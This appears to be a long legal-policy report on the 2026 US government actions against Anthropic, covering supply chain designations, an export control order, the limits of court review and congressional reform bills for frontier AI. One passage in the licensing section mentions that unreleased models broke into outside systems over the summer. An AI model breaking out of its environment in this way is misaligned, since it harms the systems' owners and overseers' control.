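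| Xiaomi | None at issue | Two pages, weak evidence | Narrow | Blocked, then delisted |
| Hesai | None at issue | Fuller after the relisting | Broad | Upheld, then reversed for lack of notice; still listed |
| DJI | None at issue | Some real evidence, key reasons classified | Broad | Upheld, then partly reopened; still listed |
| WuXi AppTec | None at issue | Detailed but wrong | Broad | Blocked |

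The best predictor of how courts ruled was whether the government had publicly stated its motive. This factor also applies most directly to an American developer, which has full First Amendment rights. Courts decided the Chinese companies' cases on evidence, statutory wording and procedure.

A thin record hurts the government under any statute, but how much evidence it needs depends on the statute's definition. The Pentagon had to prove control to list Xiaomi, but only had to show government help and a contribution to the defence industry to list DJI. Section 1260H does not threaten an American developer without the Chinese ties it describes. FASCSA is the closer parallel because the D.C. Circuit's September reading of it covers control that developers openly exercise over their models.

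A plausible security concern helped the government in the Hesai and DJI cases, since armies use both lidar and drones. It did not help in the WuXi case, because Boasberg was willing to defer to the Pentagon's judgment about risks but not to its misreading of a percentage. Michael made the same sort of factual error when he believed that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. The government's worry about trained refusals is more like the evidence against DJI, because Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some requests.

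The ruling for Hesai may help Anthropic more directly. Garcia held that the Pentagon needs a specific reason to act before giving notice, not just a general appeal to national security. He doubted that a warning would have let Hesai hide anything, because the company already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. Anthropic knew too, since Hegseth had threatened the designation in person a week before he signed it. But five weeks after the Hesai ruling, a different panel of the same court accepted after-the-fact notice for Anthropic. The government can argue that Anthropic's case is different because FASCSA expressly allows urgent exclusions and the country was at war. But Congress cannot waive due process by statute, so the Pentagon should still have to explain what was urgent.

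A company that wins in court may soon be listed again. Boasberg left the Pentagon free to relist WuXi with accurate reasons, and the Pentagon had relisted Hesai on the same day it withdrew the first listing. An AI developer that wins only because the record contained too little evidence could face a better-written designation within months. Officials have more trouble overcoming a finding of retaliation, because a judge who has found that they wanted to punish a company will be suspicious of their next memorandum too.

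## What limits court review of these powers

Judges struck down Trump's orders against the four law firms, but an AI developer may get no ruling, or one that comes too late or covers too little. Congress has barred court review of some actions and limited it for others. Where review is available, judges defer more to officials on national security, and officials can sometimes withdraw an order before a court rules on it.

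### The bid protest bar in Section 3252

A company that thinks an agency unfairly excluded it from a purchase normally files a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. Section 3252, published in the U.S. Code as *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, bars such protests if the defence secretary decides to withhold the basis for the exclusion. He must first find in writing that disclosure would pose a greater risk to national security than secrecy. The Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS) repeat the bar in *233.102 General*.

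The bar did not affect Anthropic, which brought constitutional and APA claims in a district court, where the government filed its whole record publicly. A future secretary could keep his reasons secret and argue that any lawsuit over an exclusion from purchasing is really a bid protest. District courts lost their power to hear bid protests in 2001, so if a judge accepted this argument, no court could hear the company's case. A judge would probably reject it for a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

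Congress has also removed some of the steps that a court could enforce. Until December 2024, Section 3252 required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. That requirement now appears only in the Pentagon's regulations. Judge Lin relied on it when she faulted Hegseth for using an assessment by the wrong under secretary. The Pentagon can amend those regulations, so the next company may not be able to make the same objection.

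### One court for FASCSA exclusions

Congress restricted review of exclusions under FASCSA much more tightly. Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, nobody may review an exclusion, or any step an agency takes to carry it out, except through a petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days or a claim under the ordinary law on contract disputes.

The D.C. Circuit must cancel an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority, procedurally defective or without substantial support. But the government can support an exclusion with classified information, privileged law enforcement material or foreign intelligence surveillance, which it shows only to the judges. A developer accused of employing a foreign agent might have to deny the accusation without learning which employee the government suspected.

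Only a party that has been notified of the exclusion can petition. A small contractor that built its product on Claude may therefore have no way to challenge the exclusion, even if rebuilding the product would bankrupt it.

### The export control exemption

The Commerce Department has even more protection from court review. ECRA's *Administrative procedure* section exempts the department's export control work from most of the APA, including the chapter on judicial review. A developer therefore cannot use the APA to challenge an export control letter as arbitrary, an argument Anthropic won against the Section 3252 designation.

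The developer could still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win. A company has to show that the agency plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In 2020 Commerce restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, because it concluded that the company used forced labour. Changji denied this and asked for an injunction, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. The district court refused, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), according to Justia.

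Anthropic might have failed that test in June. Commerce's theory that letting a foreigner use a chatbot counts as an export is doubtful, but a judge could find it wrong without finding it plainly forbidden. Anthropic's constitutional claims would have had a better chance, because the exemption covers only the APA. Moloney (2025) found that Commerce's decisions to list foreign parties often lack transparency, involve long delays and get little judicial review. An American developer has stronger constitutional rights than most of those parties, but it faces the same exemption.

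### Contract claims and the Court of Federal Claims

If an agency cancels a contract, the company generally has to take its claim to the Court of Federal Claims or an agency appeals board, after asking the contracting officer to pay. The court can award money, but it generally can't make the agency resume the work. The award may be small, because most federal contracts let the government end them "for convenience". A developer that had done $50 million of work on a $200 million contract could recover roughly the value of that work and the cost of shutting it down, but not its expected profit on the rest, unless it proved that the government had acted in bad faith.

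Government lawyers therefore have a reason to describe a retaliation case as a contract dispute. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a challenge to cancelled teacher-training grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Four months later, in a case about medical research grants, it sent the challenge to the cancellations there but left the challenge to the underlying policy with the district court. An AI developer could likewise have to challenge a ban in one court and the loss of its contracts in another. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by challenging the government's orders without asking for payment.

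### Deference on national security

Government lawyers often rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. Granting a clearance means predicting how a person will behave, and the Court thought outsiders were badly placed to do that.

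*Egan* was about security clearances, but its reasoning can be extended to suppliers. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government, Judges Katsas and Rao asked whether the law allowed them to overrule Hegseth's judgment about a supplier. Katsas was concerned that the model was unpredictable and might not do what the government wanted. But *Egan* made an exception where Congress has specifically provided for review. Congress did so in section 1327, so the D.C. Circuit can defer to the Pentagon's predictions but cannot refuse to review the exclusion.

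During his campaign, Trump called for a ban on Muslims entering the country, and as president he restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court considered his statements but upheld the restrictions 5–4 because national security could reasonably explain them. A government lawyer could cite the case to argue that a judge should disregard Trump's insults about Anthropic if national security could reasonably explain the action against the company. But the Court used a lenient test because the case was about admitting foreigners. In a case about retaliation against an American company, the judge has to decide what actually motivated the official.

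Some evidence suggests that deference is weakening. Donohue (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, argues that courts have become less willing to defer on national security. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court also told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. The ruling should help a company whose case depends on what "manipulate" means, but it helps less if the dispute is about what the company might do in a war.

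In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Lin quoted a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The government won the 2010 case, so a court can accept this principle and still defer a good deal to the executive branch.

### Secret and late evidence of motive

A company claiming retaliation needs evidence of what officials were thinking, and the government holds most of it. Under section 1327, the D.C. Circuit reviews a record of the information that the official "relied upon". That record might not include an email in which the official celebrated punishing a critic, because the official would be unlikely to claim to have relied on it.

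Judges can look outside the official record if they already suspect bad faith. Judge Lin considered Michael's "very close" email as evidence of pretext under the APA because the record already contained significant signs of pretext. The constitutional claims also allowed her to consider a wider range of evidence. A company punished by a more discreet official might never find enough evidence to persuade a judge to look outside the record.

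Agencies can also supply better reasons later by reconsidering a decision and issuing a new one. The Pentagon's decision on reconsideration reached Anthropic 16 days after the hearing in Washington, and the D.C. Circuit accepted further written arguments until August. In San Francisco, the government added two declarations that Michael wrote after Anthropic sued. That partly backfired, because Judge Lin treated his changing explanations as a sign of pretext.

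Outsiders have a harder time challenging an order if it is secret. Just Security noted in June that the government had not published the order about Fable 5, the reasons for it or its legal basis. A customer suing at that point would have had to guess which law Commerce was using.

### Suing the president

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency", so the APA does not apply to him. Courts are also very reluctant to issue an injunction against him personally. Companies instead sue the officials who carry out his orders, as the steel companies did in 1952. This usually works, but only if an official has acted or is about to. If a president urged private companies to drop an AI developer and no agency acted on his words, the developer might have nobody to sue.

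A company that wins an injunction usually can't recover the money it has already lost. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), a suit by an air force analyst who lost his job after telling Congress about cost overruns, the Supreme Court gave presidents complete immunity from damages for their official acts. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court refused to let people seek damages from federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't provide damages either. If an official drives away a company's customers for a month before losing in court, the official and the government may therefore pay nothing beyond legal fees.

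### Whom an injunction protects

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits how many people can benefit from one lawsuit. District judges had blocked Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had probably exceeded their powers, and that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

*CASA* did little harm to Anthropic, since the company was the target of the ban and needed protection from every agency it had sued. The ruling would matter more if the Pentagon excluded three developers for refusing the same clause and only one of them sued. An injunction for that developer would not automatically protect the other two. They could file their own lawsuits or join a class action. *CASA* also left open whether a judge can use the APA to cancel an unlawful policy for everyone.

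ECRA's exemption probably makes that last option unavailable for an export control letter. If Legion LegalTech had won its case over Fable 5, the government could have argued that the judge should restore access only for Legion. An injunction won by Anthropic would have helped the public much more.

### How long the 2026 cases took

Anthropic filed both its lawsuits on 9 March. The San Francisco court granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later, 27 days after Trump's ban, and the injunction took effect a week after that. The final ruling came on 27 August, 181 days after the ban.

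The court in Washington took 28 days to deny Anthropic's request for a stay. Anthropic welcomed the court's promise of a faster schedule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but the court did not rule until 170 days after the denial. The ruling came 206 days after Hegseth's determination and three weeks after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude.

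Half a year is fast for a major case against the government. The delay mainly harms a company without interim relief, because its customers and engineers have to plan as if the exclusion were permanent. Whether a judge suspends the order in the first month may therefore matter more to the company than the final ruling.

### How an order can end before a ruling

Commerce's export control letter lasted only 18 days. Legion sued on the 11th day, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so once an order ends, the government can ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. Legion dropped its lawsuit before a judge had to decide whether it was moot.

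Anthropic would have had good arguments for continuing such a case. An agency can't end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that it can't reasonably be expected to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end his lawsuit. Lutnick promised less, since he expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

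Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but always end too soon for a ruling. The Supreme Court has treated two years as too short for courts to finish reviewing a government purchase, so 18 days would easily qualify. The company would still have to show that it could reasonably expect the same treatment again.

Like Legion, though, most companies would probably drop their lawsuit once their product was back online, especially since continuing it might provoke a new order. An official who expects this can use a weak legal theory for two or three weeks, get concessions from the company, and withdraw the order without a court ever testing the theory.

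### Two statutes for the same exclusion

An official can also protect an exclusion by basing it on more than one law, as Hegseth did with Section 3252 and FASCSA. Anthropic then had to win in two courts to sell to the Pentagon again.

This makes a large difference to a company's chances. If it had a 60 per cent chance of winning each case and the cases were independent, it would have a 36 per cent chance of winning both. The real figure would be higher because the cases share many facts, but it could not exceed 60 per cent. Adding a statute takes the government little more than some paperwork, while the company has to pay for a second set of appeals.

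After the September ruling, an official choosing just one law would probably choose FASCSA. It defines risk more broadly and allows secret evidence, and the only court that can review it has already interpreted it in the government's favour. The full D.C. Circuit could change that interpretation if it rehears Anthropic's case.

### The argument for limited review

Soldiers may die if a judge wrongly keeps a supplier in a weapon system, whereas wrongly excluding the supplier costs a company money. Judges also see only one supplier's case, through lawyers' arguments, while the defence secretary can ask commanders what happens when a model refuses a task, compare the alternatives and consult intelligence that he cannot safely publish. If he is wrong, Congress can question him and voters can punish the president, but voters cannot remove a federal judge who makes a mistake.

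AFPI, the think tank that supported the government in Washington, made a moderate version of this argument after Judge Lin's August ruling. It agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But it thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product.

Supporters of limited review can also point to Anthropic's victory in San Francisco. One judge stopped a president's order across much of the government in less than three weeks, during a war, and the agencies complied. She read the government's evidence, found a central factual error in it and ruled against the administration on nearly every claim. On this view, the existing limits only prevent judges from running military procurement and leave them plenty of power to stop abuse.

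This argument is strongest for predictions about how a model will behave in combat. It is weaker for facts that a judge can check without military expertise, such as whether Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, and for motive, which judges assess all the time. It is also weaker under FASCSA, because the judges may see secret evidence that the company lacks.

The San Francisco case shows that court review can work when officials announce their reasons on social media and use a law that permits an ordinary lawsuit. It is weaker evidence that review would work against an official who keeps his views private and uses FASCSA or an export control letter.

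### Courts, standards and waiting times

The times below are measured from the government's action. The entries for the Defense Production Act and contract claims describe the usual rules because neither led to a ruling in the 2026 disputes.

| Tool | Court | Standard | Time to relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential ban on federal use | District court, in a case against the agencies | Constitution, plus the APA for final agency actions | Injunction after 27 days, judgment after 181 |
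| Section 3252 designation | District court; no bid protest if the Pentagon withholds its reasons | Constitution and APA | Injunction after 23 days, judgment after 177 |
| FASCSA exclusion | D.C. Circuit only | Constitution and grounds similar to the APA's, partly on secret evidence | None: stay refused after 36 days, petition denied after 206 |
| Export control letter | District court | Constitution, or a plain violation of a clear limit in ECRA | No ruling: Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
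| Defense Production Act order | District court | Probably Constitution and APA | Never issued against an AI developer |
| Loss of a security clearance | District court | Constitution at most, and the government disputes even that | Law firms' and Zaid's cases on appeal |
| Cancelled contract | Court of Federal Claims or an agency board | Breach of contract, usually for money only | No ruling |

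## What Congress has done and could do

Congress wrote the statutes that officials used against Anthropic in 2026, and it could narrow any of them. Members sent letters, questioned officials and proposed amendments, but by 8 December Congress had not passed a law limiting supply chain designations or export control letters.

### Why Congress can't easily take a power back

Congress once had an easy way to correct an official who misused a delegated power. Nearly 200 statutory provisions let one or both houses cancel an executive decision by vote, without the president's signature.

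The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States, and the House of Representatives voted to overrule the judge. The Court held 7–2 that such a vote is legislation, so both houses must pass it and the president must have the chance to veto it. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to either write impossibly detailed laws or hand over its power without a check.

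Congress has mostly continued to delegate power to the president. If he vetoes a bill that takes back one of his powers, he keeps the power as long as 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives support him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248–181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed.

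Congress has more leverage over powers that expire. The Defense Production Act will lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews it, and agencies' power to exclude suppliers under FASCSA ends in 2033. A president who wants to keep such a power must accept whatever conditions Congress attaches to the renewal. Section 3252 and the Export Control Reform Act have no expiry date, so they stay in force if Congress does nothing.

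Congress could use funding in much the same way. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global. Congress could grant the increase on condition that BIS spends none of it enforcing a private letter that stops sales inside the United States. Trump could veto that bill, but BIS would then have to wait for its money. But the condition would normally last only a year.

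Reporting duties are weaker. Hegseth sent Congress incomplete notices about the Section 3252 designation, which took effect anyway. The Senate can also extract promises from officials before confirming them, but has no simple way to enforce those promises afterwards.

### Letters, a hearing and a failed amendment

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made the most direct attempt to change the law. He proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One opponent said that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not "jam it into this amendment".

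That objection is only partly convincing. Congress doesn't need a complete AI policy to decide whether a security designation is a proper response to a company's refusal to accept a contract term. But members would have had to agree on which products are "high-risk", and a vague definition could have protected suppliers whose refusals caused real danger.

Liccardo was also one of the four House members from both parties who wrote to Lutnick about the June export order. Lutnick is not publicly known to have replied. He lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic, and nothing suggests that the letter influenced him.

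Members of both parties criticised BIS at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing in July. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

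Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, thought BIS was doing too little. Four committee chairmen had written to the agency in October 2025 asking it to act on high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment and undersea cables, and he wanted to know why it had not. BIS had also not added anyone to its export blacklist since that month, the longest gap since 2008. The four chairmen were from the president's party and had waited nine months for action, so a letter from four ordinary members was unlikely to achieve much.

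Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more congressional hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control in January. Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December as part of an inquiry into Nvidia chips that reached China. A committee with subpoena power could demand the government's assessment of Fable 5 as it stood on 12 June, which Kessler did not describe. The administration could still resist for months because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies Congress.

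### The defence bill for 2027

The defence bill is a good place to put reforms, because Congress passes one every year and presidents rarely want to veto it. The Senate committee reported its version for fiscal 2027 on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators agreed. A provision from either earlier version becomes law only if that text includes it, both chambers pass the text, and Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

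The House showed little interest in restraining the designations. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, includes about 320 proposals, none of which concerns the designation of an American AI company. The list omits amendments that never got a place on the floor, so a member may have proposed one. The House Armed Services Committee, which wrote the House bill, had approved it 44–12, with only Democrats opposed, and its *FY27 NDAA* promotes the bill as advancing dozens of Trump's executive orders.

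Some provisions would have given officials more power. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that Section 1522 of the House bill would let the Pentagon ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. The risk to American developers depends on which platforms qualify. In the June committee session, Representative Elise Stefanik proposed referring every company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies for a possible government-wide exclusion, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #6* (2026). Her proposal would strengthen FASCSA in practice, but against the foreign targets that Judge Henderson thought Congress had in mind.

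Representative Wesley Hunt offered an amendment to stop courts from issuing injunctions that impair military readiness, fuel supply or logistics. He offered it alongside another about a California oil pipeline, so he was probably thinking of fuel. But if it had been law, the government could have argued that Judge Lin had no power to block the Section 3252 designation.

Both the House and Senate bills would limit the defence secretary's power over contractors. Section 811 of the House bill would restrict his power to interrupt progress payments without evidence of wrongdoing. The Senate bill would limit his ability to change missile manufacturers' contracts or intervene in their internal affairs. But it would also write into law Trump's order on share buybacks and dividends, under which the Pentagon could suspend payments to a contractor and limit its future contracts. Field's comparison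 mentions no special protection for AI developers.

Rules on weapons could prevent some disputes. Senator Mark Kelly amended the Senate bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House bill would make the Pentagon review its policies on autonomous weapons and AI targeting. The House also adopted an amendment by Representative André Carson requiring public summaries of the Pentagon's regular reports on the subject.

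If Congress banned a military use outright, a developer could accept an any-lawful-use term without permitting that use. The Pentagon could not undo the ban by rewriting its own policies. Anthropic's other exception would remain in dispute, since none of these provisions restricts mass surveillance of Americans. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also found important gaps in senators' proposals to protect civilians.

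### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network, as Rozenshtein explains. It was mainly a response to Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them. The Senate had not passed it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June.

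The bill would address a loophole, because a company can train a model on a rented chip as well as on one it owns. But it could also strengthen the weakest part of Lutnick's order, the theory that letting a foreigner use a chatbot is an export. The effect would depend on whether the final text covered AI models as well as chips, and foreigners inside the United States. Congress could reduce the danger by specifying which technology and countries the bill covers, and by requiring BIS to publish a rule before restricting access to a product with millions of users.

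### Three bills that would let the government block a model

In December members of Congress had three major bills on frontier AI before them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
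| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |

Supporters want the government to have the power to block models because voluntary promises have not prevented serious incidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws (ARI 2026). Their list of minimum requirements did not include a right of appeal for developers. The groups were mainly worried about companies escaping regulation, which is reasonable after unreleased models broke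 into outside systems over the summer. But officials can also misuse the power to block models.

A licensing system is especially open to misuse through delay. Suppose two developers submit equally capable models on the same day, and the regulator approves one after ten days but is still questioning the other developer after four months. The second company has lost months of sales, perhaps to the first, and has no refusal to appeal. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, a developer would therefore need a firm deadline and a right to go to court, or to release the model, once the deadline passed. If an official instead had to issue an order to stop a release, as Lutnick did in June, a judge could at least review the order.

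A binding safety standard can restrain officials as well as companies. If a published rule bars models that can write working attacks on a power grid, a developer whose model passes the test can cite the result when an official objects. The SAFE AI Act would help by requiring the government to set standards. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave developers freer, but the lack of binding standards might make it harder to show that an official had blocked a model unfairly.

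Outside testers could also make favouritism more difficult. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, a commerce secretary who wanted to block a rival's model for political reasons might have to explain why he was disregarding a favourable report from an independent organisation. Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act imagined competing verifiers that the government "can actually count on", as Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom put it in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The verifiers would be less independent if the commerce secretary could remove their accreditation at will, because they would be reluctant to contradict him.

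The SAFE AI Act's greatest weakness as a safeguard against favouritism is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, Lutnick or his successor could stop a model with clearer legal authority than he had in June, but without most of the new system in place. Hashim also objects to the delay, because models may become much more dangerous in 18 months. Congress could answer both objections by starting the standards sooner, or by making early halting orders expire after a few weeks unless a court extended them.

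All three bills could also leave the existing powers in place. A developer that passed every test might still receive an export control letter unless the new law made its own procedure the only way to restrict a model on safety grounds. The government would want an exception because export law also deals with spying and stolen model weights, but a narrow one would be enough.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and *Congress moves at tech pace* praised them for turning a discussion draft into a bill in only seven weeks. Obernolte has not joined the revised version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The White House has moved faster without a new statute. Its AI task force told frontier developers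 to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### A foreign-adversary requirement

Congress could also amend the laws that officials have already used. Trade groups want the supply chain statutes used only against foreign threats. Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, called the designation "a tool normally reserved for foreign adversaries" (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). Congress could make that practice law by allowing agencies to exclude only suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs.

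But American suppliers can be dangerous too. In 2020 federal agencies discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and used it to enter government networks. Russia did not own or control SolarWinds, so an ownership rule would have prevented agencies from using the supply chain laws against its product, though they had other cybersecurity powers.

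A better rule would be based on where the threat comes from, regardless of who owns the supplier. It could cover foreign interference with any product, and malicious or covert acts by anyone, including an American engineer who sabotages a model. This would be close to Judge Henderson's reading of FASCSA. The law would not cover a supplier that openly refused to allow a particular use of its product, so the Pentagon would have to respond through ordinary purchasing decisions. Those decisions are slower when a product is already in many contractors' systems, so Congress might need to give the Pentagon a simpler way to remove a product without calling its maker a security risk.

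### A ban on designations over contract disputes

Congress could instead forbid agencies from designating a supplier a supply chain risk because it refused a contract term. This would protect companies in Anthropic's position more directly, but some contract disputes reveal a real danger. If a supplier threatened to switch off an air defence system during a war unless the Pentagon doubled its payments, the Pentagon would have good reason to treat that supplier as a security risk.

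An official could also get around a simple ban on retaliation by citing another reason. Congress could make that harder by putting the burden of proof on the government. If an agency designated a supplier within, say, six months of a contract dispute or public criticism, the government would have to prove that the agency would have designated the supplier anyway. The D.C. Circuit did not require that proof in Anthropic's case.

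The Supreme Court's concern in *Mt. Healthy* about bad employees also applies to suppliers. A supplier that expected to be excluded could start a dispute to gain protection. This would help it little if the agency had already recorded its security concerns, so the rule would mainly hurt officials who wrote their reasons afterwards.

### An expiry date for export control letters

Is-informed letters are meant for urgent cases, so Congress could make each one expire after 60 days unless BIS replaced it with a published rule. Every developer could then read and comment on the rule, and BIS would find it harder to restrict one company's model while ignoring similar ones. BIS could put the rule into force immediately and take comments afterwards, as it did with its November rule on chips.

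BIS would object that publication could warn a foreign buyer which suppliers or products the agency was watching. Congress could let BIS renew a letter in secret if it gave the congressional committees its reasons, but a careless committee might approve every renewal without reading it.

An expiry date of even 30 days would also have done nothing for Anthropic in June, because Lutnick withdrew his order after 18 days. To restrain short orders, Congress would have to require BIS to give the company its evidence within a day or two, and let a judge hear an objection within a week. It could limit these requirements to letters that shut down a product Americans are already using, so that ordinary letters about chip shipments would be unaffected.

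### Faster court review

Congress could also remove the exemption that keeps most export control decisions out of review under the Administrative Procedure Act, at least when a letter stops domestic sales. It could require the D.C. Circuit to rule on challenges to FASCSA exclusions within 90 days. The court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's first petition.

Judges might make more mistakes under such a deadline, particularly with classified evidence about a technology they don't know well. If unsure, they might also defer to the government even more than they do now. A faster ruling alone would not have helped Anthropic in Washington, where it would still have lost. Faster review would be most useful together with a narrower definition of supply chain risk.

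Trump would have little reason to sign a separate bill containing any of these limits. Congress would have a better chance if it attached them to something he wanted, such as the renewal of the Defense Production Act, which the House added to its defence bill in July. From January, Democrats will decide what reaches the floor, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Some Republicans may have reason to support limits, since the next Democratic president would inherit the same powers.
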